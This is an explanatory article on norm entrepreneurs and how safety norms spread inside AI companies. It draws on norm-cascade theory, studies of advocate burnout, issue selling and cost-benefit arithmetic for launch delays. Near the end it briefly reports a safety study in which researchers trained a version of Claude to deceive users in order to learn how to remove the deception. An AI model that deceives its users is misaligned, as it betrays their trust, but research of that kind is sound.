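# Norm entrepreneurs and safety norms inside commercial organisations

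## What a safety norm is and who promotes it

A norm entrepreneur is a person or group that tries to get others to adopt or keep a norm, meaning a standard of conduct that people treat as right and expect of one another. Scholars in sociology, law and political science developed the idea to explain large public changes, such as the end of the slave trade, votes for women and the ban on land mines. Norm entrepreneurs also work inside companies, as when an engineer keeps trying to persuade colleagues that nobody should ship an untested product. A safety norm is a norm about the precautions people should take before or during risky work, even when these take extra time or money. Airlines, hospitals and chemical plants have long depended on safety norms, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are now working out their own.

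### Norms, rules, policies and habits

When researchers in international politics define "norm" at all, they mostly use one of two very similar definitions. One comes from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as doctor, state or engineer. *What Isn't a Norm?* (Jurkovich, 2019) breaks this definition into an actor, an action, and a sense that the actor ought to perform the action. A community has to share all three, and they have to be specific enough that one could point to somebody who broke the norm.

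An example of a safety norm would be that AI developers ought to test a new model (the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot) for dangerous behaviour before they release it. The actor is the developer, the action is testing before release, and the "ought" shows when people disapprove of a developer who skips the testing.

A claim about what ought to happen, such as "AI ought to be safe", is a moral principle rather than a norm if it doesn't specify who must act. Everybody can agree with it, but when a model turns out to be unsafe, nobody in particular has failed. Jurkovich gives the example of a society that believes nobody should have to live on the streets but responds only with sadness, because its members have never settled whose job it is to prevent homelessness. Similarly, a company's staff can all favour safety without being sure who has to do what before a launch.

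A norm differs from a habit in that people think they ought to follow it. Many American adults drink coffee in the morning, but this is only a habit, because nobody shames the ones who don't. The two are easily confused because the word "norm" can mean either. *Norms in Law and Economics* quotes the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who noted that the word covers both what is normal and what people should copy to escape punishment. A team may run the same tests before every launch simply because the software starts them automatically. If someone switched the tests off, colleagues would object if running them was a norm, and wouldn't mind if it was only a habit.

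Jurkovich also distinguishes norms from conduct beyond the call of duty. If colleagues admire the engineer who stays late to run extra tests but think no less of the one who goes home, extra testing is not (yet) a norm among them.

Written rules and company policies also differ from norms. A rule exists because someone with authority issued it, and a policy is a company's statement of what it will do. Management can quickly adopt or withdraw either, but a norm exists only as long as people hold one another to it. Lawmakers and managers write many norms down, but a written rule can also exist without a norm behind it. Jurkovich points out that a treaty can establish a right to health without creating any shared expectation, even among the states that ratified it, about who must provide the care. Similarly, a launch checklist is a rule without a norm if everyone fills it in the night before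 and nobody minds.

### How to tell whether a norm exists

Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of it in what people say. Those who break a norm feel obliged to justify themselves. In their example, the United States continued to use land mines in South Korea but kept explaining why it had to, which would have been unnecessary without an emerging norm against land mines.

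The test for whether a norm exists leaves out behaviour because researchers want to know whether norms change what people do, and treating the behaviour as proof of the norm would make their argument circular. A norm can therefore exist even when powerful actors break it. Norms also vary in strength, since communities agree on some far more widely than on others.

This test is fairly easy to apply to a company. Suppose a manager decides to release a model before the safety tests are finished. If the manager gives reasons when announcing the release, promises to complete the tests next week and asks a senior colleague to approve the exception, the company has a norm of testing, even though the manager has just broken it. If nobody thinks to mention the tests, the company probably has no such norm.

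A justification is evidence of what the speaker expects the audience to disapprove of, which may not be what the speaker personally disapproves of. A press office might justify to the public a shortcut that nobody inside the company minds, in which case the norm exists among the public but not among the staff. Silence is also hard to interpret, because people stop discussing a norm once they take it for granted, as Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge. Silence about testing could therefore mean that everyone tests or that no one does. The reaction to an actual breach would show which is true.

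### From moral crusaders to norm entrepreneurs

The sociologist Howard Becker introduced the term "moral entrepreneur" in *Outsiders* (1963), a book about how societies come to treat certain people as deviant. He argued that no act counts as deviant until somebody has made a rule against it, and that making rules takes effort. His main example was the marijuana user. He described two sorts of moral entrepreneur, rule creators and rule enforcers. A rule creator is typically a crusading reformer so disturbed by some evil that he feels nothing will be right until there is a rule against it. Rule enforcers include the police agencies that administered Prohibition. Becker did not much idealise the crusaders, who included campaigners against alcohol as well as campaigners against slavery. *We Are All Entrepreneurs Now* (Pozen, 2008) traces the later history of the idea.

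In 1990 the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann extended Becker's idea across national borders, describing "transnational moral entrepreneurs" who rouse public opinion at home and abroad. Another political scientist, John Mueller, used the term "norm entrepreneur" at a conference in 1993. The American law professor Cass Sunstein, who is often credited with inventing the term, made it popular among lawyers with *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996).

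Sunstein added an explanation of why such people sometimes succeed very fast. Many people follow norms that they privately dislike, because breaking them would damage their reputation. A norm can therefore look secure when hardly anyone supports it. A norm entrepreneur takes advantage of this by signalling commitment to an alternative and building a coalition, so that the next person risks less by defying the old norm. Each person who joins reduces that risk further. Sunstein called this process a "norm bandwagon" and used "norm cascade" for the rapid shift that can follow. His examples were the end of apartheid in South Africa and of Communist rule in Eastern Europe, where many people were hostile to the regime but most hid it until they could safely say so.

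Finnemore and Sikkink took the idea of a norm cascade from Sunstein and placed it within a longer account of how norms develop. Their norm entrepreneurs are more calculating than Becker's crusaders. They may act from conviction, but they plan how to change what other people want and how those people see themselves.

Not everyone finds the concept useful. The legal scholar Robert Scott remarked that people used to call norm entrepreneurs busybodies, and several reviewers of a later book on the subject doubted that the notion adds anything to older ones such as marketing or trend-setting. They have a point, because the label describes a kind of activity and does not explain who succeeds. The label also does not imply approval. Richard Posner, a judge and legal theorist, wrote of entrepreneurs of bad norms, and Finnemore and Sikkink observe that no norm is bad in the eyes of those who promote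 it. A manager who teaches new recruits that good engineers ship fast is also promoting a norm. Advocates of testing before release have to compete with that manager, since older norms are always in place when a new one is introduced.

### The three stages of a norm's life

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the development of a successful norm into three stages, which they call emergence, cascade and internalisation. The cascade begins at a tipping point, when enough actors have adopted the norm for it to spread without the kind of campaigning that started it. Different people advance the norm at each stage, for different reasons.

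| Stage | Main actors | Motives | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working from some organisation | Empathy, altruism, belief in the norm; sometimes a new view of their own interests | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that already follow the norm, international organisations, campaign networks | Wish for legitimacy, conformity and esteem | Socialisation through praise, pressure and example |
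| Internalisation | Professions and the officials they train | Little conscious motive, because people take the norm for granted | Professional training and habit |

Women's suffrage shows the pattern over a century. Finnemore and Sikkink begin with the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, an early women's rights meeting in the United States. Campaigners founded an international suffrage association in 1904. By 1930 twenty countries had given women the vote, roughly one every four years since Seneca Falls. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, more than two a year.

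The reasons for adoption changed along with the pace. Before 1930, every country that introduced women's suffrage did so under strong pressure from a suffrage movement at home. After 1930, countries introduced it without such pressure, because voting rights for women had become part of what a respectable state was supposed to have. New Zealand, Australia and Finland went first, ten to twenty years ahead of great powers such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Today the norm is internalised, meaning that hardly anyone debates whether women should vote.

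Not every norm gets this far. Many suffrage campaigners also ran a powerful temperance movement, which never reached a tipping point internationally. Fifty years into the suffrage campaign, an observer would have had trouble distinguishing its progress from that of the temperance movement.

### What changes inside a company

Finnemore and Sikkink's article hardly mentions companies, though a footnote describes activists who lobby polluting firms directly, as in the campaign against McDonald's clamshell sandwich containers. But their scheme can apply to business at two levels. Across an industry, companies take the place of states, and a few start testing before release and others copy them. Within a single company, the norm spreads among staff. The two levels also interact. Finnemore and Sikkink describe domestic campaigners who hold a minority view and use an international norm to strengthen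 their case at home. An engineer who tells management that every serious competitor already runs a certain test does much the same.

The most obvious difference is hierarchy. Campaigners can rarely force a powerful state to act, so they have to persuade it. A chief executive can order testing to start the next day, so an advocate inside a company may need to convince only one person, whereas the suffragists had to convince parliaments and publics. This can make adoption much faster, but an order only creates a policy, and staff who test just because they were told to will stop if the instruction changes. Quick adoption from above is therefore poor evidence that the norm has advanced far among the people who do the work.

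Hierarchy also puts the advocate's livelihood at risk. A company can dismiss an employee and so remove her from the community whose norms she wanted to change, whereas the government could imprison suffragettes but not expel them from the country. An employee can also resign. Sunstein notes that people who dislike the norms around them may leave for a more congenial group, sometimes at great personal sacrifice. If an employee does this, the pressure for change inside the company may weaken.

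Followers of a new norm can face risks, as leaders do. In *Beyond the Norm Entrepreneur Model*, a study of diplomats at the United Nations, Ambrosetti objects that the usual accounts treat compliance with a new norm as professionally risk-free. Diplomats face sanctions from one another under norms that predate any campaign. Employees likewise face existing expectations, such as loyalty and following instructions, so a colleague who merely obeys a new safety norm by reporting a failed test the day before a launch may also suffer professionally.

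Unlike countries that gave women the vote, companies that adopt a safety norm may lose ground to rivals that don't. A company that holds a model back for a month of tests gives its competitors a month, and investors and customers may notice. Land mines are a closer parallel than suffrage, because a state that gives up a weapon may worry about enemies that keep it. The norm against land mines spread widely even though the United States stayed out of the 1997 treaty. That is mildly encouraging for safety norms, but a company that skips the tests can perhaps take customers from those that run them, a risk that the treaty's signatories did not face from governments that refused to sign.

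### Who promotes safety norms from inside

Internal advocates are people who promote safety or ethics norms within their own company, whether or not that is their job. At an AI company, some are safety researchers, who study how models fail or could do harm. These researchers often design the tests they want the company to use, so they can show colleagues exactly what each test detects.

Ethics and compliance officers check products and conduct against the law, company policy or stated principles. They look most like Becker's rule enforcers, and Pozen sees no clear reason to call enforcers entrepreneurs. That doubt is reasonable for an officer who only processes forms, but an officer who tries to convince product teams that launching without safety tests would be wrong, and not just against procedure, is a norm entrepreneur in the full sense.

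Ordinary engineers have no mandate to speak for safety, but they build the product and may be the first to see a shortcut. Some arrive with norms their employer never taught them. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that professional training, besides passing on technique, teaches doctors to put life first and gives economists and lawyers their own biases. An engineer who learned elsewhere not to release untested work may object to a rushed launch without thinking of it as advocacy.

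It is harder to say whether executives count as norm entrepreneurs. Scholars of international norms disagree over whether governments can be norm entrepreneurs or can only sponsor them, though most accept that governments can be. By the same reasoning, a founder who campaigns among the staff for testing before release is a norm entrepreneur. Unlike most norm entrepreneurs, the founder can give orders, but will find it unusually hard to learn whether the staff agree.

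## Why advocates act at a cost to themselves

An engineer who objects to a launch may annoy her colleagues, miss a promotion or lose her job. If she is right, most of the benefit goes to users. The suffragettes also accepted personal hardship when they chained themselves to fences, went on hunger strike and refused to pay taxes. Finnemore and Sikkink discuss their case and conclude that, for many social norms, it is very difficult to explain what motivates norm entrepreneurs without referring to empathy, altruism and ideational commitment.

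### Empathy, altruism and ideational commitment

Empathy is the capacity to share in another person's feelings or ideas, and it can lead people to care about others' welfare for its own sake. Altruism means acting to benefit another person even at the risk of significant harm to oneself. Finnemore and Sikkink take this definition from Kristen Monroe, who thought that altruism rests on a simple but deeply felt sense of common humanity. People with ideational commitment promote a norm because they believe in its ideals, even if doing so has no effect on their own well-being.

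Empathy, altruism and ideational commitment can occur separately inside a company. A support worker who reads complaints from people harmed by a chatbot may feel empathy and do nothing about it. A tester who risks a promotion by reporting a failed test acts altruistically if she does it to protect users. An engineer may believe that releasing untested work is wrong without picturing any particular victim. Ideational commitment may matter especially in AI safety, because many of the harms that advocates worry about have not happened yet, so there are no victims to sympathise with.

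Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is Henry Dunant, a Geneva businessman who had started building a wheat mill in Algeria but could not obtain the land concession it needed. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's short biography, *Henry Dunant (1828-1910)* (1998), he decided to approach the French emperor Napoleon III, who was commanding troops in northern Italy. Dunant therefore came to the battle of Solferino in 1859 on business. There he saw thousands of soldiers killing and maiming each other, and he organised aid on his own initiative, according to the Nobel Foundation's *Henry Dunant*. He later helped found the organisation that became the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war.

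Henry Dunant's Algerian company went bankrupt, partly because he had neglected it for his humanitarian work, and in 1868 a Geneva court sentenced him for fraudulent conduct, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Henry Dunant a tragic hero* (2018). He fell into poverty, though he later shared the first Nobel Peace Prize.

Dunant's aid at Solferino looks like empathy, and his treaty campaign looks like ideational commitment, since it protected soldiers he would never meet. His altruism is harder to establish. His bankruptcy shows that he lost a great deal, but he may not have seen it coming. His sacrifice also did not keep the Red Cross going. Gustave Moynier, a jurist and rival of Dunant's, became president of the committee in 1864 and held the post for 46 years.

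### The decision to speak up

Sunstein offers a more general account of why people do things that seem to go against their interests. He argues that a choice depends on the option's intrinsic value and its effects on the person's reputation and self-image. Someone may watch a public television programme because she enjoys it, because it impresses her friends and because she likes to think of herself as a person who watches such things. Norms work like taxes or subsidies by changing how an act affects a person's reputation and self-image, so her behaviour can change even if the act's intrinsic value to her stays the same.

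Sunstein does not give a formula, but his account is easy to write as one. Suppose an employee is deciding whether to tell a launch meeting that a safety test has failed. She speaks up if

V + R + S > C

Here V is the value she places on speaking up in itself, mainly because it might prevent harm. R is the effect on her reputation at work, which is negative if people would think less of her. S is the effect on her self-image, compared with staying silent. C is the material cost, which is the time she spends plus the chance of losing her job multiplied by what the job is worth to her. C is an addition to Sunstein's three considerations.

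The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary. The job is worth 100 and the time costs 1.

| Invented situation | V | R | S | V + R + S | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team, 2% chance of dismissal | 4 | −5 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Stays silent |
| Supportive manager, 2% chance of dismissal | 4 | −1 | 3 | 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Speaks up |
| Supportive manager, 10% chance of dismissal | 4 | −1 | 3 | 6 | 1 + 10 = 11 | Stays silent |

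In the ordinary team, the employee expects colleagues to see her as a nuisance, so she keeps quiet. A manager who thanks people for bad news removes most of that penalty, and she speaks up. Then the company publicly dismisses somebody who criticised an earlier launch. She raises her estimate of her own risk of dismissal from 2% to 10% and goes quiet again, even though her manager is as supportive as before. She would have kept speaking up if she had put the risk below 5%.

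At a 10% risk, only someone with an S above 8 would still speak up. A public dismissal therefore silences people with moderate convictions and leaves advocacy to those who would find silence hardest to bear. They then have fewer allies, which probably makes their position worse.

*RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025), an interview study of people who promote responsible AI inside technology companies, cites research by Zanin, Bisel and Adame on how talk about ethics spreads at work. In that research, employees found it easier to raise ethical objections and trusted one another more when leaders talked about moral questions. This is some evidence that one manager can change how a whole team weighs the risks of speaking up.

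Employees cannot always estimate the costs, though the formula assumes they can. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation*, a former Twitter employee describes the release of the "Twitter Files", internal material that included staff members' names and old messages. Workers who had enforced the platform's safety rules faced death threats, and some had to flee their homes. They had worried about hackers and embittered colleagues, but nobody had expected their employer to expose them.

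### What years of advocacy do to people

Promoting a norm usually means speaking up many times, which wears people down. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, realised after two years at the company that she needed a break. She was having regular breakdowns, a therapist helped her see that she was burnt out, and she took medical leave. Heikkilä (2022), in *Responsible AI has a burnout problem*, reported that many others had similar experiences.

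Duran and colleagues studied this more systematically, interviewing 22 people who described themselves as advocates of responsible AI, 16 of them at one large company. Only eight had this work in their job descriptions. Another six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the remaining eight raised problems as they came up in other jobs. Interviewees described drawing up plans on top of their normal duties, asking for resources and being refused repeatedly. Because most of them cared personally about the work, the refusals hurt more, and several doubted they could continue long term.

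One of these advocates now worked mainly with colleagues who cared, because dealing with those who didn't was so draining. This is a sensible way to avoid exhaustion, but it hurts the norm because the people who most need persuading hear less from the advocate.

Other employees never speak up, a reluctance to raise moral objections that researchers on workplace communication call the "moral mum effect". Duran and colleagues explain that people learn at work not to voice such concerns, and that it is awkward to imply that a colleague, especially a more senior one, is behaving unethically. An employee can therefore care a great deal about users and still describe a dangerous shortcut as a minor technical issue.

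Advocates who care most can also suffer the most. In *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust-and-safety professionals, who deal with harmful content and behaviour on online platforms. Most were current or former managers. One interviewee said that nobody would stop her taking sick leave for her mental health, but she kept working because many more people would see the harmful material if she didn't look at it. A colleague who cared less would presumably have taken the leave. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found that ethics workers from marginalised backgrounds faced greater career risks.

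The work can even damage the motives that brought people to it. Some of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees reported shutting down emotionally and feeling less empathy, such as becoming irritated with users who fall for misinformation. But interviewees also said that remembering whom they were protecting helped them persist, and one argued that her own experience of mental illness made graphic material easier to handle. Shulruff and Menking conclude that emotion is an asset in this work and that companies should support it better.

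Much of the strain seems to come from the employer. *Trust & Safety*, a study based on 15 interviews, argues that companies recruit trust-and-safety staff for their passion and then place them in a corporate culture that doesn't value it. The study finds that this mismatch does more damage than the often horrible content. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with nine AI practitioners, similarly describes people who often had to justify fairness work against deadlines and budgets, and whose good intentions became diluted over time.

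Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026), in *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, argue that burnout can be a sign of moral injury, the damage to a person's conscience when she commits, witnesses or fails to prevent something that violates her moral beliefs. They think it commonly arises in technology companies when staff see a harm that could feasibly be reduced and the company decides to ignore it. If they are right, time off will not help much. In terms of the formula, a committed employee loses reputation if she speaks up and self-image if she stays silent. However, their article is an opinion piece, and the only rate of moral injury they give, at least 50%, is for combat veterans.

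None of these studies shows how common burnout is among safety advocates, or whether they suffer more than other technology workers. The samples could bias the findings in either direction. All but two of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees still worked in trust and safety or related technology jobs, so the study mostly misses people who burnt out and left the industry. Duran and colleagues recruited volunteers, who may have had more to complain about than advocates who did not come forward. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), another study of AI ethics in industry, found that ethics professionals rely heavily on "aggressive personal initiative and emotional labor", and recommended large surveys of practitioners.

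### Whether advocates are sincere

A sceptic could reply that advocates gain more from their work than they admit. Safety work can bring status, including conference invitations and the admiration of colleagues. Employees who own shares in an AI company may profit if a reputation for caution raises its value. Warnings that a model is dangerous can also work as marketing, because they imply that the model is powerful.

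Critics often accuse technology companies of "ethics washing", which Ali and colleagues, quoting another author, define as fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in fair AI systems. This accusation is against the company and could be true even if everyone on its ethics team were sincere, and their sincerity may make the exaggeration more convincing.

Interviews are weak evidence of motives, since people like to give admirable reasons for what they do. Protecting users was by far the most common motive among Shulruff and Menking's interviewees. Pay and recognition came up less often, and people disagreed about them. One interviewee claimed to work as a mercenary, selling time to do a task, but also found it amazing to work on something that affects hundreds of millions of people. Shulruff and Menking note that an earlier study by Denyer Willis, which included 64 interviews, concluded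 instead that trust-and-safety professionals mainly aim to protect their companies. Both findings could be true, because somebody who took the job to protect users may spend most of the day protecting the company.

Watching what advocates do when their possible motives conflict would be more informative. If they mainly want status, they should put more effort into talks and public statements than into tedious tests that nobody outside the team will see. If they mainly care about their shares, they should become quieter when a delay threatens the company's value, and researchers could compare employees who have large holdings with those who have none. Concern for share value does not easily explain an employee who is prepared to give up equity to speak freely, as Daniel Kokotajlo was when he left OpenAI in 2024. If advocacy is marketing, advocates should publicise dangers that make the product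 look powerful and keep quiet about faults that make it look badly built. Comparing internal reports with public statements would help test this.

Even a costly sacrifice doesn't prove that an advocate is acting altruistically. Sunstein points out that people who reject a widely held norm may be closely following the norms of a smaller group. A researcher who resigns in protest, for example, may lose money but gain the admiration of safety researchers elsewhere. But if a sceptic counts a clear conscience as a selfish reward, no conduct could count as altruistic, and the claim that advocates act selfishly becomes impossible to test.

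People probably don't need pure motives to promote or follow safety norms. Finnemore and Sikkink reject the idea that following norms and pursuing goals rationally are opposites, and in their three-stage account late adopters mostly have different motives from the pioneers. Henry Dunant, who later helped found the Red Cross, was at Solferino on business concerning a mill. An engineer who runs a safety test in the hope of promotion will find the same faults as one who runs it out of concern for users.

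Still, some people have to believe in the norm, because colleagues will admire an engineer for testing only if enough of them sincerely think that testing is right. Conviction also matters when the rewards change. If the company starts promoting whoever ships fastest, employees who tested to advance their careers have a reason to stop, while those who tested because they thought it was right will have to sacrifice more to continue.

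## Persuading a company that safety is in its interest

Some advocates don't feel that they are giving anything up. An engineer may oppose a rushed launch because she thinks a disaster would ruin the company that pays her salary. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that many norm entrepreneurs act in their own interests, but have come to understand those interests differently. With these redefined interests, they no longer see following the norm as a sacrifice.

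An advocate who sees her interests this way still has to persuade others to share her view. The suffragists had a clear idea of women's political interests, but most women did not share it at first, so the suffragists had to convince them that the vote was worth pursuing. The Red Cross had to persuade military leaders that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning wars.

This was a modest claim, because a commander could accept it and still want victory as much as before. He only had to believe that leaving ambulances alone would not lose him the battle. He might even gain, if the enemy then spared his own wounded. This kind of argument changes people's beliefs about how to reach a goal, but not the goal itself. Norm entrepreneurs often try to change the goal as well, which is harder. Finnemore and Sikkink note that rational-choice theory can model how new information changes someone's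 strategy, but not how persuasion changes their underlying preferences.

Both kinds of persuasion happen in companies. Suppose a safety researcher convinces the chief executive that a dangerous model would drive away customers. The executive still wants revenue, and now believes that testing protects it. If the executive instead comes to think that a decent company doesn't release untested models, the goal itself has changed. The executive would order the tests either way, so ordinarily nobody could tell which had happened. The difference would show if testing stopped protecting revenue, because an executive persuaded only by the risk of losing customers would no longer have that reason to test.

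### Framing a precaution

Framing means choosing the words and comparisons through which people understand an issue. Norm entrepreneurs often use it to attach a new norm to one that people already accept. Finnemore and Sikkink describe campaigners who made little progress when they called a practice "female circumcision", because many people thought well of male circumcision. When the campaigners called it "female genital mutilation" and described it as violence against women, they tied it to established human rights norms and gained support. Similarly, associating chemical weapons with poison, which states had already prohibited, helped sustain the ban on them.

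Software companies already have norms that an advocate can use in this way. Most engineers would object to shipping a product with a known security hole. If an advocate describes a model's willingness to help with a cyberattack as a security hole, colleagues know how serious it is and which team should fix it. Ethics staff do something similar when they say that their work produces a better product. However, some harms are hard to describe as defects. A chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it may be working exactly as its designers intended, so nobody will report the dependence as a bug.

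Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, cited by Finnemore and Sikkink, argue that norms spread best across cultures when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. This might explain why norms against smoking became more powerful once people knew about second-hand smoke. If the same holds inside companies, an advocate should find it easier to persuade a company to take precautions against a chatbot that encourages self-harm than against a future system that escapes human control, even if the second danger is greater.

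### Selling an issue to management

Researchers who study organisations call this kind of persuasion "issue selling". Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford developed the idea in 1993 to explain how middle managers get top managers to pay attention to an issue. Top managers can attend to only a few of the issues that reach them, and the importance of each is open to argument, so what they act on depends partly on who argues for it and how.

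MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* summarises a 2001 field study in which researchers asked 42 middle managers at a non-profit hospital to describe successful and unsuccessful attempts to sell an issue. Some of the issues concerned staff and patient safety. The managers presented issues as business plans or connected them to other goals, which the researchers called packaging. The managers also involved colleagues and superiors, and thought about timing, formal channels and how much they needed to learn before speaking.

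An AI safety researcher who wants a new test could connect it to a contract that the sales team hopes to win, ask the head of product to support it before the meeting, and propose it while the launch schedule can still change. The hospital study does not show how much any of these steps would help, because it covers one organisation and relies on managers' memories.

People also choose when to raise an issue. *Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997) reports two studies of middle managers, who most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture as signs of a good time to do so. This complicates research on persuasion, because if people speak up mainly to bosses who are likely to agree, their arguments will look more effective than they are.

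### Moral arguments and business arguments

Employees tend to think that economic language works best on management. In *The money or the morals?* (2019), Mayer, Ashford and colleagues tested this belief with three field surveys and an experiment. They studied social issues, such as protecting the environment and reducing poverty, and counted an attempt to persuade a manager as successful if the manager gave the issue time, money or attention. The American Psychological Association summarises each part in *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019).

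The first survey asked 141 working adults about times they had raised a social issue with management. Almost half had done so, and they reported the most success when they had made a moral argument and presented the issue as fitting the organisation's values. The second survey covered 88 pairs of employees and managers. The employees described their arguments and the managers rated the results, so the finding did not depend on employees' opinions of their own success. Managers committed more resources after moral arguments that fitted the organisation's mission than after economic arguments or moral arguments that didn't fit it.

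A further survey of 305 pairs found the same pattern. Mayer and colleagues concluded that moral language worked because managers expected to feel guilty if they refused, not because it inspired them to do good.

In the experiment, the researchers asked 170 adults to imagine that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company and that an employee had proposed a green technology. This time the economic argument was more persuasive than the moral one. Mayer suggested that participants may have answered according to how they thought managers ought to decide, because the case was hypothetical.

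That may be right, but the experiment was the only part in which the researchers, rather than the employees, chose the arguments. In the surveys, employees may have saved moral language for managers they already knew to be sympathetic. The manager's sympathy would then explain both the choice of argument and its success. Mayer (2016) reported no effect for the business case in slides summarising five studies, which is hard to reconcile with the published experiment.

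The surveys do give an advocate a reason to connect a moral argument to something the company already claims to value. Mayer warned that a moral argument without this connection may backfire by drawing attention to how little the issue has to do with the company's main work. At some AI companies the connection is easy to make. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which expresses concern about a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions". An employee who objects to a hurried launch can cite the charter.

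Business arguments for safety may still be useful. The surveys concerned social causes, most of which lie outside a company's main business. A company can lose customers over a fault in its own product, so the economic argument for safety has a stronger basis.

### How much safety a delay has to buy

The economic argument can be written as a formula. A precaution pays if the fall in the probability of an incident, multiplied by what the incident would cost the company, exceeds the cost of delay:

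(p₀ − p₁) × L > D

Here p₀ is the probability of an incident without the precaution and p₁ the probability with it. L is the company's loss if the incident happens, and D is the cost of delay. The company breaks even when the precaution lowers the probability of an incident by D/L.

Suppose an incident would cost a company $5 billion, and delaying a launch for a month of safety tests would cost $50 million. (All the figures are invented.) The tests have to reduce the probability of an incident by 1 percentage point to break even. If they reduce it from 4% to 2%, they save an expected $100 million, twice the cost of the delay, and the advocate easily wins the argument.

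Then a rival announces a similar product. Customers who would have waited a month may now go elsewhere, which raises the cost of delay to $150 million. To justify the delay, the tests would now have to reduce the probability by 3 points, but they still reduce it by only 2. The company no longer has a business case for the tests, even though the model is just as dangerous and the tests would find the same faults.

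A company's size also limits how much it can lose from an incident. If it has only $2 billion, it cannot lose more than that, however much damage the incident does to other people.

| Invented situation | Most the company can lose | Cost of delay | Break-even fall in probability | Do tests worth 2 points pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company, no close rival | $5 billion | $50 million | 1 point | Yes |
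| Rich company, close rival | $5 billion | $150 million | 3 points | No |
| Poorer company, no close rival | $2 billion | $50 million | 2.5 points | No |
| Poorer company, close rival | $2 billion | $150 million | 7.5 points | No |

For society, the tests may be worthwhile in all four cases. Most of the extra $100 million that a company loses to its rival is revenue the rival gains, so it is not a loss to society. The harm to the public is just as large when the company can't pay for it.

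Trout (2025) lists both problems among the reasons companies take too little care in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Another is that founders in a young industry are overconfident, which would lead them to underestimate p₀. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, argues that market forces add to the incentive to take care where accidents are small or involve the product's own users, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that mainly hurt other people. The business case is therefore likely to be weakest for the dangers that worry many AI safety advocates most.

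An advocate who argues in these terms also has to supply numbers. The cost of a month's delay is fairly easy to estimate from sales forecasts, but nobody can say with much confidence that a set of tests reduces the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a similar difficulty at the World Bank, where many economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. A manager who accepts safety work only when it has a convincing estimate behind it will tend to reject precautions against unfamiliar risks.

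A company that tests only because testing is profitable has a reason to stop when that changes. Some evidence also suggests that arguing from profit weakens the moral case. Ethical Systems' *The Psychological Cost of Companies Sounding Ethical for Money* reports Ruttan and Nordgren's finding that values people hold sacred erode when organisations use them for gain. An advocate who has always defended testing as good for sales may struggle to make the moral case for it when sales suffer.

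The business case can still be a reasonable place to start. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that repeated behaviour can turn into habit and then into a norm that people no longer question. A company that begins testing to please customers may hire testers and train new engineers to expect tests, and some of those engineers will object if a manager later proposes to stop. It is partly a matter of luck whether the norm forms before testing first causes an expensive delay.

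Standing on principle is sometimes profitable. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. However, that dispute was public, and customers are unlikely to reward a company for an extra month of tests they never hear about.

Advocates can also try to change the payoff. If the two companies in the example agreed to test for the same month, neither would lose customers to the other, and the cost of delay would fall back towards $50 million. Felstead argues that AI companies could cooperate in this way, for instance by agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. But competition law restricts rivals' agreements to limit output, and fear of an investigation may deter companies from even those agreements that would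 benefit the public.

### The "race to the top"

The AI industry's best-known argument that safety and commercial success go together comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All seven of its founders had worked at OpenAI and, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, said they left to build a company that put safety first. Anthropic holds that a careful company has to be among the developers of the most capable models to influence the rest. It calls this strategy a "race to the top".

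Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assumes that a sizable number of organisations can build powerful AI, so the risk depends heavily on how they build it. A successful company can show that responsible practices are commercially possible, and rivals that compete with it for staff and customers then have a reason to copy them. Anthropic also thinks that safety research requires studying advanced models. Vox described one project in which Anthropic researchers tried to train a version of Claude to deceive users, so they could learn which techniques would remove the deception.

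This argument redefines the interests of both managers and employees. Managers hear that safety will help the company compete, while employees who care about safety hear that they should want the company to succeed commercially. An engineer who might otherwise have objected to a launch can come to see it as a contribution to safety.

Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

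A more public example came in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that every leading AI company should admit independent evaluators and give them employee-like access, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Alberto Romero reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced soon afterwards that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

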